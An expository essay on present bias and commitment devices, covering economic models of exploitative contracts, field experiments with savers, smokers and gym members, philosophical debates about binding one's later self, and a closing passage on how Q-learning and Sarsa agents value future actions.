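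Competition between sellers does not remove the problem. In *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control* (2010), Heidhues and Kőszegi study lenders who compete until they make no profit. A borrower can repay early, late or in some combination, and the lender offers a cheap plan for prompt repayment and an expensive one for delay. The borrower accepts because of the cheap plan and ends up on the expensive one.

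Suppose that repaying an amount x at one date costs the borrower x²/2 in utility, that β is 0.5 and that the interest rate is zero. Their formulas give the following contracts:

| | Sophisticated borrower | Any borrower with β̂ above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Borrows | 2 | 3 |
| Expects to repay | 1 early, 1 late | 1.73 early, nothing late |
| Actually repays | 1 early, 1 late | 1 early, 2 late |
| Expected long-run payoff | 1 | 1.5 |
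| Actual long-run payoff | 1 | 0.5 |

The lender would lose money if the borrower repaid promptly, but it knows the borrower won't. Because the loan looks cheap, the borrower also takes out too much. The contract is the same whether β̂ is 0.51 or 1, so the payoff again jumps when the borrower predicts their own choices exactly.

Some self-doubt protects an agent much less when a lender designs the contract than when the agent chooses its own penalty. According to *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control*, a borrower whose beliefs are tightly centred on the true β still does much worse than a sophisticated one, because the lender redesigns the contract to exploit whatever optimism remains. Pessimism does not harm the borrower in this market.

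Heidhues and Kőszegi see the same pattern in credit cards that charge no interest if the customer pays in full, but charge interest on every purchase if even $1 remains unpaid. Such terms do not prove that lenders are exploiting naivety, but they are the opposite of what we would expect under the obvious alternative explanation, that borrowers have consistent preferences but don't know whether they can repay quickly. Lenders would then offer them more expensive loans that let them delay repayment cheaply, much like flexible airline tickets.

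The proposed remedy is to ban large penalties for postponing small amounts. Under the ban, borrowers who slightly misjudge their β only slightly misjudge what they will pay, so they lose little. The ban helps less if borrowers are very naive. American rules from 2008 and 2009 similarly restricted mortgage prepayment penalties and some credit-card charges.

### Why long contracts may do less harm

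The credit model has only three dates. Gottlieb and Zhang extend it to many and find that exploitation can produce a nearly ideal result. At each date, the contract offers the consumer a large reward at the end in return for consuming very little at the next date. The consumer plans to make this sacrifice, but when the time comes it chooses an alternative that postpones it by one more date. It repeats this until the last date, when no further delay is possible. Its consumption is therefore well balanced until the end, when it is too low.

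The following losses come from their formulas, with β = 0.5, δ = 0.9, no interest and utility equal to the square root of consumption. Each is the share of total consumption whose loss would be equally bad according to the agent's long-run preferences.

| Number of dates | Loss to a naive or partially naive consumer | Loss to a sophisticated consumer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.1% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 10.3% |
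| 30 | 0.01% | 9.8% |

The sophisticated consumer does worse because it signs at a date when it can consume immediately. It uses its power to bind itself much as the borrower did with the cake. With 30 dates, it takes 48% of the money immediately, although 19% would be best by its long-run preferences. The naive consumer takes about 19%, because the reward it expects to earn makes saving look attractive. In long contracts, then, the consumer's welfare drops abruptly when its self-knowledge becomes exact.

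The result still holds if firms do not know how naive each consumer is. In Gottlieb and Zhang's analysis, naive consumers still get the same contracts even when some of the firm's customers are sophisticated. If the firm is a monopolist, the contract still becomes efficient as it gets longer, but the firm takes so much of the gain that the consumer would have been better off refusing the contract.

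Other conditions matter more. If firms do not know β itself, they offer too little saving to all but the least present-biased consumers, however long the contract. The result also fails if consumers can deal with several firms at once, as they can with credit cards, because they can borrow from one firm to escape another's terms. In other models, contracts can be costly to consumers even over a long horizon. In *Exploitative Contracting in a Life Cycle Savings Model*, Sulka calculates that a naive saver who chooses among profit-maximising providers loses 8% of their pension wealth, which reduces their expected consumption in retirement by 3% a year.

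For work, the effect is reversed. Gottlieb and Zhang show that a naive agent with a fixed amount of work keeps postponing part of it to the next date, each time expecting to finish everything then. Suppose the total effort is 7 over three dates, an effort of e has a disutility of e²/2, β is 0.5 and δ is 1. The naive agent does 1, then 2, then 4, for a total disutility of 10.5. The total would be 8.2 with an even split, and it is 8.8 for the sophisticated agent, which does 1.4 at the first date and 2.8 at each of the others.

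## What experiments with people have found

In 2003, a small rural bank in the Philippines began offering some of its customers an account that locked their money until they reached a date or balance they had chosen. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, so customers who trusted their future choices had no financial reason to want it. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin designed the account to test whether people would bind themselves in this way and whether it would help them save (*Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, 2006).

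"Tying Odysseus to the Mast" (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports an experiment at a Philippine bank with a savings account that locked customers' money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The researchers surveyed 1,777 current and former customers. The bank then offered the account to 710 of them, and 202 (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more among customers assigned to receive the offer than in a control group the bank did not contact, a difference equal to about 80% of the assigned customers' average savings at the start.

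Much of this gain came from a minority of customers. Half of the accounts still held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos. The account did not oblige anyone to add money, and only two customers set up automatic transfers. Of the 62 customers who had locked their savings until they reached a certain amount, six had reached it, and all six locked the money up again. Some of the gain may also have come from the sales visit. The bank encouraged another group to save without offering them the lock, and the average difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. But Ashraf and colleagues found that customers offered the lock were more likely to increase their savings.

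The survey had included hypothetical choices between a smaller sum of money and a larger one a month later. Women who were impatient when the smaller sum was immediate, but patient when both sums were months away, were 16 percentage points more likely to open an account. This estimate is imprecise, and the 5-point difference for men could be due to chance. Some women may also have wanted to protect their savings from their families. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, the offer led married women with little bargaining power at home to spend 1,457 pesos more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances.

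A contract to stop smoking is harder to explain in this way. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) reports an experiment in which staff of the same bank approached smokers in the street and offered them such a contract. Those who signed up deposited at least 50 pesos and could add more each week. After six months they took a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, they got their money back, and if they failed or missed the test, it went to charity. Only 11% signed up. They staked an average of 550 pesos, about a fifth of a month's income, and 66% of them failed.

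The offer still seems to have helped people quit. The researchers tested the smokers again at 12 months, with little warning and no money at stake. Those who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group, in which 9% to 15% passed. Only about 4% of the smokers offered the contract both signed it and passed the first test, so unless chance inflated the higher estimates, the contract must also have helped some people who failed it or never signed. Several clients who failed told the researchers that they had still spent less on cigarettes, so losing the deposit doesn't prove that the contract harmed them.

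### Savers who set their own penalties

John let savers choose their own penalty, so her experiment more closely tests the idea that people pick penalties that are too small. She surveyed 913 people, 94% of them women, in poorer areas near two branches of another Philippine bank. Marketers then helped them plan how to save for a coming expense, such as school fees, and offered everyone a free ordinary account containing 100 pesos. They also offered half of the people an instalment account and a quarter a locked account like the one Ashraf and colleagues designed, and made no further offer to the remaining quarter.

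The instalment account committed savers to a deposit every week or two for three to six months. Savers chose a penalty, which they had to give to charity if they fell three deposits behind. The minimum penalty was 150 pesos, or 250 for larger savings goals, which is roughly a day's wage.

| | Instalment account | Locked account |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the offer | 114 of 423 (27%) | 92 of 219 (42%) |
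| Extra bank savings per person offered the account | 429 pesos | 148 pesos |
| Extra bank savings per person who accepted | 1,392 pesos | 303 pesos |
| Failure among those who accepted | 55% defaulted | 79% made no deposit after the first |
| Change in the chance of buying what they had planned | +12 points | +13 points |
| Change in the chance of borrowing to buy it | +4 points (could be chance) | +12 points |

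The instalment account raised savings by much more on average, but most of the people who accepted it ended up paying a penalty. Of the 63 who defaulted, 31 lost everything they had deposited. The 51 who completed their plans account for most of the gain. (Savers might simply have moved money from elsewhere, and John found no sign of this, but her data on other savings are too noisy to rule it out.)

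Several findings suggest that the penalties were too small. Eighty percent of savers chose the lowest penalty the bank allowed. More than half of the defaulters stopped right after the opening deposit, as we would expect if the penalty had never been enough to motivate them. When the marketers later offered a second round, 71% of the defaulters declined, compared with 35% of those who had completed their plans.

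John also tried to measure how well people knew their own present bias. She asked them to imagine winning ten restaurant dinners to use over two years, and to say how many they would ideally use in the first year and how many they would be tempted to use. She used the difference to measure the temptation they expected. Among people whose choices about money showed present bias, each extra dinner in this difference was associated with a chance of accepting the instalment account about 7 percentage points lower and, for those who accepted, a penalty about 22 pesos higher. This fits the theory that people who know their weakness either choose a stronger penalty or decline the account. But only 22% of the defaulters, about 14 people, showed present bias in the money questions. John thinks the questions missed many cases, because 36% of the sample always took the earlier sum, which hides any reversal.

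Bad luck seems unlikely to explain most of the defaults. If random emergencies had forced people to stop, about the same share of the remaining savers should have dropped out each week, but 31% dropped out after the first deposit and far fewer at later stages. In John's follow-up survey, people reported about 3 emergencies per 100 people per week, and nobody reported more than one every five weeks. When a tropical storm struck in December, 41 accounts were already in default. The contract waived the penalty for medical emergencies, deaths in the family and natural disasters, but nobody used this clause. Emergencies may still explain some of the defaults, which were more common among savers who reported the serious illness or death of an earner in the household.

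Other kinds of misjudgement are harder to exclude. Women with less say over household money were more likely to default but no less likely to accept, so they may not have expected the resistance they met at home. John also points out that a saver who knows her β exactly will choose a penalty only just large enough, so any small unforeseen cost will make her default. In the worked case, a penalty of 2 fails if the task turns out to cost 7.1 instead of 7. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that many savers underestimated what it would take to keep them saving, but weaker evidence that they did so because they misjudged their present bias.

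### Gym members who committed in both directions

Economists have often treated people's acceptance of a commitment device as proof that they know about their present bias. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, tested this on 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Members chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The second option offered no extra money, so its only attraction was the pressure to go. The researchers also offered the opposite contract, which paid $80 only for 11 visits or fewer. In two of the three waves, they also offered both contracts with thresholds of 8 and 16 visits.

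| Target | Committed to at least this many visits | Committed to fewer visits | Share of the first group who also committed to fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64% | 34% | 47% |
| 12 | 49% | 31% | 43% |
| 16 | 32% | 27% | 43% |

A member could want either contract as a way to control their later choices, but that motive can't explain choosing both. About a fifth of all members chose both at the 12-visit target. Members who accepted one contract were also more likely to accept its opposite.

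Carrera and colleagues conclude that many people misjudge the value of an unfamiliar contract or tend to say yes to offers. Such errors don't cancel out when the choice is yes or no. If only 5% of people want a contract but 10% choose the wrong option by mistake, 14% will accept it. Few members failed the attention checks, and excluding them made almost no difference. Members had not confused the two contracts either, since those who expected to visit often thought they would do well under one and badly under the other. The contracts for fewer visits were also nearly as popular among members who expected to exceed the limit by several visits.

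The researchers also measured awareness of present bias without using commitments. Suppose a member expects to make eight visits. If she has no self-control problem, an extra dollar per visit should be worth about $8 to her. If she values it at more than that, the excess is what she would pay for the extra motivation. On average, members were willing to pay $1.78 for each additional visit that the payments would get them to make. So they were partly aware of their present bias, but this measure was only weakly related to whether they accepted commitments. It did not even distinguish the members who committed only to more visits, though they might seem to be the ones who really wanted self-control.

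Members were also too optimistic. Without any payment, they expected to go 11.5 times in four weeks but went 7.2 times. The researchers tried to correct this for a random half of the members. Showing them a graph of their past visits had no effect. In later waves, the researchers also asked them to estimate their past attendance from the graph, and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their future attendance by about one visit a week. This made their forecasts more accurate and increased the value they placed on extra motivation, but the share who accepted contracts for more visits was 8 percentage points lower than the 52% among members who had not received the information.

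In the simplest models, learning about their bias makes people want commitment. But when attending is harder on some days than others, a member who learns how often she stays at home also learns that she may well lose the $80. Like Laibson's calculation, this suggests that many sophisticated agents would do best to refuse such contracts. The members who overestimated their attendance most were more likely to accept them.

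### What the gym contract cost its users

In the third wave, the researchers gave some members the 12-visit contract at random, largely regardless of whether they had wanted it. Among those who had wanted it, the contract raised attendance by 3.5 visits, but 35% still missed the target.

Carrera and colleagues estimate that members who accepted the 12-visit contract lost an average of $18.69, judged by their long-run preferences. The average losses were $7.91 for the 8-visit contract and $10.51 for the 16-visit one. Their figures imply that the extra exercise under the 12-visit contract was worth about $2.50 more per person than the effort it took, but that members forfeited an average of about $21 each by missing the target.

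If the forfeited money goes to somebody else, and so isn't a loss to society, offering the contract produced a gain of $1.21 per member, counting those who refused it. A subsidy of $1.90 per visit would raise attendance as much as the contract did and produce a gain of $4.39. The subsidy would do better because it encourages everyone equally on every day, whereas the contract affects only those who accept it and has most of its effect near the end of the four weeks, when members hurry to reach the target. The contract therefore gets some people to go on days when going is very inconvenient, while others skip days when going would have been easy.

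This comparison assumes that raising money for the subsidy costs nothing, and it measures welfare by the long-run preferences. It also covers only a single all-or-nothing contract, so one with smaller or more gradual penalties might have done better.

### Estimates of β and β̂

The payments per visit also allowed Carrera and colleagues to estimate both kinds of present bias. In their model, the cost of going to the gym varies randomly from day to day, and a member goes whenever the cost is below β(b + p). The expected number of visits in four weeks is then

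28 × (1 − e^(−β(b + p)/C))

- b is the later benefit of a visit, as the member sees it.
- p is the payment per visit, which members receive after the four weeks.
- C is the average cost of going.

Replacing β with β̂ gives the number of visits that the member expects to make. The gap between forecasts and actual visits shows how far β̂ is above β, and the amount that members would pay for extra motivation shows how far β̂ is below 1. The best fit has β = 0.55, β̂ = 0.84, b = $9.66 and C = $14.81. With these values, the formula comes fairly close to the data:

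| | Formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Actual visits, no payment | 8.4 | 7.2 |
| Actual visits, $7 per visit | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| Expected visits, no payment | 11.8 | 11.5 |
| Expected visits, $7 per visit | 17.1 | 17.7 |

The researchers didn't reward accurate forecasts, because a sophisticated member could have used the reward as a commitment device, by forecasting more visits than she expected and so giving herself a reason to go. Without a reward, some members may have reported their hopes instead of their expectations. If that explained the optimism, the information treatment should also have changed the estimates of β or b. But β was 0.54 with and without the treatment and b hardly changed, while β̂ fell from 0.86 to 0.78.

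Carrera and colleagues also list five other studies that estimated both values. The last column below shows the share of their present bias that people foresee, calculated as (1 − β̂)/(1 − β). It is 0% for a fully naive agent and 100% for a sophisticated one.

| Setting | β | β̂ | Share of the bias foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquito nets | 0.31 | 0.73 | 39% |
| Care for high blood pressure in India | 0.37 | 0.80 | 32% |
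| Gym visits | 0.55 | 0.84 | 36% |
| Stopping smoking | 0.67 | 0.85 | 45% |
| Payday loans | 0.74 | 0.77 | 88% |
| Unpleasant tasks in a laboratory | 0.85 | 1 | 0% |

In four of the six settings, people foresee between a third and a half of their bias, so partial naivety appears to be common. Estimates of β vary too much to give a single figure for people in general. The studies differ in their methods and participants, and β can vary widely even within one study. In the gym study, it was 0.38 for members with below-average past attendance and 0.68 for the rest, though both groups foresaw 36% of their bias. Payday borrowers, who often face the same decision repeatedly, may predict their own choices better because they have learned from experience.

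### When people keep their commitments

Some commitments have much higher success rates. In *Self-Control at Work*, Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan let data-entry workers choose a daily output target and cut their pay if they missed it. In Schilbach's experiment in India, participants could choose to receive a payment only if they passed a test for alcohol, instead of receiving it unconditionally. John collected the results of these and other studies:

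| Study | Accepted | Succeeded | Cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giné and colleagues, smoking | 11% | 34% | the deposit, 277 pesos on average |
| John, instalment savings | 27% | 45% | 150–300 pesos |
| Carrera and colleagues, 12 gym visits | 49% | 65% | $80 |
| Schilbach, sobriety | 49% if free, 32% if costly | 63% | 30–60 rupees a day |
| Kaur and colleagues, work output | 36% | 97% | half of the day's earnings |

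The workers chose cautious targets, but the researchers set a high penalty that the workers could not reduce. In John's experiment, savers chose their own penalty, and most chose the smallest. John identifies the large fixed stakes and modest targets as the notable features of the work contracts.

Timing may also matter. The work and sobriety contracts applied day by day, so one failure cost a single day's money, while a smoker or gym member who failed lost the whole stake after weeks or months. Workers could also try the contracts repeatedly, and Carrera and colleagues think their first choices included some mistakes. No experiment varied these features one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

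Schilbach's study also gives better evidence of real demand for commitment, because about a third of participants chose the sobriety contract even when it cost them money. John reports that the contracts reduced heavy daytime drinking, so a participant who failed some tests might still have benefited.

Deadlines have had mixed results. Giné and colleagues report that in a study by Ariely and Wertenbroch, 37 of 51 business students chose binding deadlines for their coursework. The deadlines improved performance, though the students did not always set them well. In an experiment by Bisin and Hyndman, the option of setting a deadline seemed to help people with one task but not people with three. According to John, 57% of those offered deadlines finished a single task, compared with 46% of a control group. With three tasks, the figures were 37% and 47%. Late work did not count, so people who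 chose a deadline badly could fail a task they would otherwise have finished later.

### Who accepts and who gains

People accept commitments less often when their own money is at stake. In the studies Carrera and colleagues reviewed, an average of 22% of people accepted penalty contracts that risked their own money, compared with 47% when the researchers supplied the money. The studies differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that many people who accept a commitment with the researchers' money would not accept one with their own in ordinary life.

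The evidence is inconsistent on whether present-biased people are more likely to accept a commitment device. Kaur and colleagues found that they were, once they had experience. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger found the same in a laboratory study of effort, but 59% of their participants accepted a commitment although only 33% showed present bias, and demand fell sharply when the commitment had a small price. Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger found in a study of food choices that present-biased people were less likely to accept. In John's experiment, present bias alone did not predict who accepted the instalment account, but it did predict who would accept and then default.

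The people who accept a commitment are not necessarily the ones it would help most. The random assignment at the gym provides the most direct evidence, because it shows how the contract affected people who had turned it down. The contract raised their attendance by 4.0 visits, slightly more than the 3.5 among members who had wanted it. These members also had about the same average present bias as the whole membership (0.50 compared with 0.55), and they foresaw about the same share of it.

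## Whose preferences decide whether binding is a benefit

Judged by long-run preferences, a penalty of 2 helps the agent in the worked task, and the 12-visit gym contract harmed the people who accepted it. But the agent that faces the penalty at date 1 knows exactly what the task costs and brings, and would rather drop it. The case for overruling that agent runs as follows:

1. At date 0 nothing is immediate, so β shrinks every cost and reward alike and cannot affect how the agent ranks them.
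2. The preferences that the agent holds at date 0 decide what is good for it at every later date.
3. So a device benefits the agent if it leads to an outcome that ranks higher when β is left out.

In *Procrastination, partial naivete, and behavioral welfare analysis*, Asheim (2008) identifies both premises and finds the second hard to defend because it makes the first self a dictator over all later selves.

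The first premise holds in the worked task only because the agent has nothing at stake on date 0. Suppose accepting the penalty also requires an immediate fee of 2. At date 0 the agent counts the fee in full but the gain of 3 as only 1.5, so it refuses. By the long-run measure it should accept, because 3 is more than 2. The long-run preferences therefore need not belong to any self that makes a decision.

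Strotz attacked the second premise half a century before Asheim. Economists often appeal to consumer sovereignty, the principle that people's own choices settle what is good for them. Strotz thought the principle "has no meaning" here, because a person over time is "an infinity of individuals". He compared the person to a family of brothers who share the income of an estate. Each year the oldest brother divides the money and then dies, and the next oldest takes over. The brother in charge could set up an irrevocable trust, or give extra to his favourites now because his successor will neglect them. If we call the trust good for the family because the first brother wanted it, we ignore the later brothers who have to live under it.

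Strotz still offered a practical rule, which was to let a person bind their own spending if the binding began a couple of years later. He wrote that Mr. Smith is probably as good a judge as anybody of how to weigh the Mr. Smith of 1960 against the Mr. Smith of 1970. Under the β–δ formula, one period's notice is enough to make the agent even-handed in this way. With a smoother curve such as 1/(1 + t), the bias never quite ends, and the tenth year from now still gets 1.09 times the weight of the eleventh.

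Distance may also make someone a worse judge. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), the economist Thomas Schelling considers a person who sets an alarm and then refuses to get up. He believes the person who set the alarm fully appreciated how unpleasant getting up would be. But he notes that he writes only when he is awake, so the self that might prefer bed "goes unrepresented".

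Some people defend the long-run standard without the second premise by treating β as a defect in the agent's decision-making, which implies that something is wrong with the later self's judgement. *Rational Self-Commitment* (Verbeek, 2007) illustrates what that might be. Its Ulysses is an office worker who wants to go home to dinner but knows he will prefer a beer when his friends call from the bar. He has reason to decide in advance because he distrusts the judgement he will make then. Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls "yucky", also foresees a change in his preferences, but he has no reason to bind himself against it because what is good for him will have changed too.

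On Verbeek's account, the earlier self has priority only when it judges better. That might justify binding Rachel, the runner, if pain distorts her thinking at mile six. The account is less helpful for an agent that knows all the facts and has a β of 0.5. We can call that agent's choice at date 1 a mistake only if we already assume that the present deserves no extra weight.

### Giving the later self a say

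Asheim proposes that one strategy is better than another only if no self is worse off under it. He compares the strategies at every point where the agent might have to decide, based on what the agent will actually do from then on. If the agent does the task in the worked example, the date-0 self gains 1.5 and the date-1 self loses 2. By this criterion, neither doing the task nor dropping it is better, so an employer who forces the agent to do the task makes the agent neither better nor worse off.

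The verdict changes if the agent binds itself at date 0. From date 1 onwards, the two strategies no longer differ at any given point, because an agent that has bound itself has no choice and one that hasn't will drop the task. That leaves only the comparison at date 0, where the device brings a gain of 1.5. Asheim calls the agent's later regret "irrelevant" if all its selves up to the commitment agreed to it. But the date-1 self loses 2 in both cases, and its loss stops counting only because an earlier self acted first. This brings back much of the dictatorship that Asheim wanted to avoid.

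We could also give the two selves equal weight and add their valuations. The total is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so binding does harm. But the sign of the total depends on how we scale the valuations and which selves we count. The date-0 self halves everything, and without that halving its gain is 3 and the total is +1. If we also count the date-2 self, which gets the 10 after an earlier self has done the work, the total is strongly positive. Strotz expected this problem, which also arises when economists try to compare the utility of different people.

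| Standard | An employer forces the task | The agent binds itself at date 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run preferences | gain of 3 | gain of 3 |
| No self may lose (Asheim) | no verdict | improvement |
| Sum of the date-0 and date-1 values | loss of 0.5 | loss of 0.5 |
| Date-1 preferences alone | loss of 2 | loss of 2 |

In an example of Asheim's, a commitment device is a clear improvement by his standard but slightly harmful by the long-run one. An agent can do a task on any date, losing 1 on that date and gaining 5 on the next, with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.8. It values acting now at 1, acting on the next date at 1.2 and acting on the date after that at 0.96, so it always wants to wait exactly one date. A sophisticated agent that can't bind itself acts with a probability of one half on each date, which is worth 1 to it. If it can commit to acting on the next date, it does so and gets 1.2. But its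 payoff by the long-run measure falls from 2.5 to 2.4, because it now always waits, when it previously had an even chance of acting at once.

### When the later self has a case

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so he can hear the Sirens safely, and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the crew know which Ulysses to trust.

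Schelling discusses a scene from an early film of *Moby Dick* in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down while a blacksmith cauterises the stump of his leg with a hot iron. Ahab understands the medical consequences but pleads with them not to do it. Schelling first thought this was an easy case, because in Ahab's place he would thank the sailors afterwards. He then wondered what his thanks would prove. If you hurt somebody else to save my life, my gratitude doesn't show that you did right, and the Ahab who gives thanks is no longer in pain. Similarly, the agent in the worked task has the reward at date 2 and its effort is over, so its approval then is weak evidence that binding was right.

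According to Schelling, the philosopher Jon Elster proposed a test for finding the authentic self. Typically one self plans ahead and tries to restrict the other, which thinks only about the present episode, and Elster took the planner to be the authentic one. The test is somewhat convincing for a smoker who alternates between wanting to quit and wanting a cigarette, because either self could in principle plan against the other. It is much less convincing in Strotz's model, where only earlier selves can bind later ones. The planner there is always the earlier self, even when that self takes out a loan to spend the money now.

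Schelling worried that the wrong self might act first. For example, Mr. Hyde might oblige Dr. Jekyll to keep a supply of the drink that turns him into Hyde. A girl with anorexia may control her eating with a determination we would admire in a dieter. He concluded that both selves can be authentic, in which case the problem is how to be fair to two parties whose needs conflict.

The later self may also have reasons for breaking the commitment that the earlier self would have accepted. Someone who has promised to forfeit money for smoking may learn that they are terminally ill, or that tobacco doesn't harm them. The two selves don't disagree here, and the contract is flawed because it doesn't allow for new facts. Or the commitment may never have been voluntary. Schelling describes a Los Angeles judge who offered probation instead of six months in jail to a woman convicted of welfare fraud if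 she agreed to be sterilised.

American law, as Schelling described it in 1982, largely favored the later self. A weight-loss clinic could not hold a client who asked to leave, whatever the client had signed, because nobody can make a legally binding promise to themselves. Schelling saw this as a gap in the law but recommended only cautious experiments. He thought the dangers were smallest where the government did not have to enforce the promise.

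If Strotz is right that the selves are separate individuals, binding oneself means binding someone else. Elster came to a similar view of politics. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he largely gave up the idea that constitutions are a form of self-binding, and pointed out that Ulysses also put wax in his rowers' ears. Jeff Sebo replies in *The Just Soul* (2014) that a person's day self and night self are much closer to each other than two people are. Even if each has its own moral claims, they are permitted to restrain each other far more often than strangers are. This makes some self-binding permissible, but it doesn't show that the later self benefits.

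### Keeping to a plan without a device

Everything so far assumes that the agent needs binding. Strotz called the best plan at date 0 a "will-o'-the-wisp" if a later self will reject it, and counted a plan as attainable only if the agent will follow it. The economist Peter Hammond defended a general version of this view, in which a choice should depend only on the consequences that are still possible, so having made a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it.

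In *Rethinking rational cooperation*, the philosopher Edward McClennen sums up the opposing view that rational agents can coordinate with their future selves and let their adopted plans guide them. He called this resolute choice. A resolute agent does the task at date 1 because it decided to at date 0. It gains 3 without paying a fee, so the device is worth nothing to it, although a sophisticated agent would pay up to 1.5 for one.

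According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), McClennen and David Gauthier argue that being rational means deliberating in the way that best serves one's concerns. An agent that always picks the best action at the moment can do worse than one that sometimes sticks to a plan, so the best way of deliberating must include some resoluteness.

The date-1 self's reason to cooperate is less clear. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* explains that McClennen thought this self has an incentive to cooperate when resolute choice gives the best result for the agent's selves together. Suppose the agent would otherwise have bought a hard commitment with a fee of 1, due at date 1. The date-1 self values keeping the resolution at −2 and the hard commitment at −3, so both selves are better off if the agent keeps the resolution without the device. But if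 date 1 arrives and there is no device, the agent can drop the task, which is worth 0 to the date-1 self. The agent has already avoided the fee, and keeping the resolution won't save it anything more.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle isolates this difficulty. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make you ill for a day. The money arrives in the morning, and you don't have to drink the toxin to keep it. Since drinking would then only make you ill, it seems impossible to form the intention. McClennen and Gauthier accept that a rational agent would drink, and would therefore get the money. Many people find this absurd and count it against resolute choice.

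Michael Bratman's version of the theory may avoid this result. He asks how the agent will see things when the plan is over. At date 2 the agent will regret having dropped the task, whereas someone who has a million dollars and hasn't drunk the toxin has little to regret. But this lets the date-2 self decide between the other two selves, and Schelling's doubts about Ahab's gratitude apply here too.

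Elster raised a more basic objection. If preferring one thing to another just means choosing it when offered both, nobody can act against their preferences, and only a device can hold them to a plan. Verbeek answers that preferences are judgements of value, so Ulysses can think the bar better and still go home because he decided to. Verbeek also denies that a decision makes the bar unavailable, because then nobody could break a resolution. His reply shows how keeping a plan could be rational, but not that any given agent will keep one. The gym members went much less often than they had expected, so people cannot rely on resoluteness.

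### Acting on a prediction of failure

Philosophers discuss whether an agent that correctly predicts its own failure should plan around it or do what it could do if it tried. They use a case that Holly Smith devised and *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986) made famous. A student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. If he agrees and writes the review, the student gets a first-rate job. If he declines, the student finds a mediocre reviewer and gets a second-rate job. If he agrees and doesn't write it, the student gets no job. Procrastinate is able to write the review, but he wouldn't write it if he agreed to.

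Actualists such as Jackson and Pargetter judge an action by what would actually follow, so they say he should decline. Possibilists say he should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to him.

The two views also differ on commitment devices. Suppose the agent in the worked task can buy the penalty of 2 for a fee of 0.2.

| Course of action | Long-run payoff | Would it happen? |
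|---|---|---|
| No device, does the task | 3 | no |
| Buys the device, does the task | 2.8 | yes, if it buys |
| No device, drops the task | 0 | yes, if it doesn't buy |

An actualist tells the agent to buy the commitment device. A possibilist tells it to save the 0.2 and do the task anyway. If the agent saves the 0.2 but doesn't do the task, it ends up with nothing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) calls this the worst outcome objection to possibilism. Possibilists reply that the agent also has a conditional obligation to buy the device if it won't do the task unaided. They can also agree with actualists that a friend who knows the agent will fail should recommend the device, even if the agent ought to do the task without it. Fred Feldman gives the example of a child who always does the opposite of what we tell him. If lives depend on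 his turning right, we should not tell him to turn right.

A drawback of actualism is that it lets people escape an obligation because of their own faults. It also seems to imply contradictory obligations, since Procrastinate ought to say no and also ought to say yes and write. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes Jackson and Pargetter's answer that he can still do everything he ought to do. If he said yes and wrote, it would be false that he wouldn't write, so he would have had no obligation to say no. By the same reasoning, the agent ought to buy the device and also ought to do the task without it.

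Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "can", both of which Smith set out. In the first sense, the agent can do the task unaided because it could take each step when the time came. In the second, it can do the task only if wanting to at date 0 would be enough to make it happen, which isn't true of this agent without help. A commitment device gives the agent the second kind of ability, which is close to Strotz's notion of an attainable plan. Most actualists think this is the kind that matters.

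The agent may not know for certain what it will do. *Probabilism* proposes a middle position for agents whose future choices are still open. If the agent has probability p of doing the task unaided, going without the device is worth 3p and buying it for 0.2 is worth 2.8, so buying is better whenever p is below 93%. The agent has to estimate p itself and judge how large a penalty it needs. If it slightly overestimates its self-control, it will choose a device whose penalty is too small to work, and an actualist who knew its true β would tell it not to buy that device.

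## Reinforcement learning agents that do or do not foresee their own choices

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. It usually has no present bias and discounts exponentially, by a factor γ (gamma) that plays the role of δ. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) calls this a standard assumption in artificial intelligence. By Strotz's theorem, exponential discounting alone never makes the agent drop a plan.

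A reinforcement learning agent may fail to do what it planned. Many learning methods make the agent sometimes take random actions so that it explores. A supervisor may override the action it selected, or a damaged motor may cause it to do something else. Someone may also change its reward function, the rule that determines how much reward it gets. Only a changed reward function gives the agent conflicting preferences over time. In the other cases, its preferences stay the same but it doesn't always act on them. Self-prediction matters in all these cases, because an agent can't value its options without assuming something about what it will do later.

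### Two ways to value the next step

Many of these agents keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward that will follow if they take action a in situation s. After each step, the agent has received a reward r and is in a new situation s′. It then corrects its old estimate:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [target − old Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α (alpha) sets the size of the correction. Two classic methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ only in the target:

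- **Q-learning:** r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) among all the actions a′ available in s′
- **Sarsa:** r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes in s′

Q-learning estimates future reward as if the agent will act optimally from the next step on, while Sarsa estimates it from how the agent actually behaves, including its random actions.

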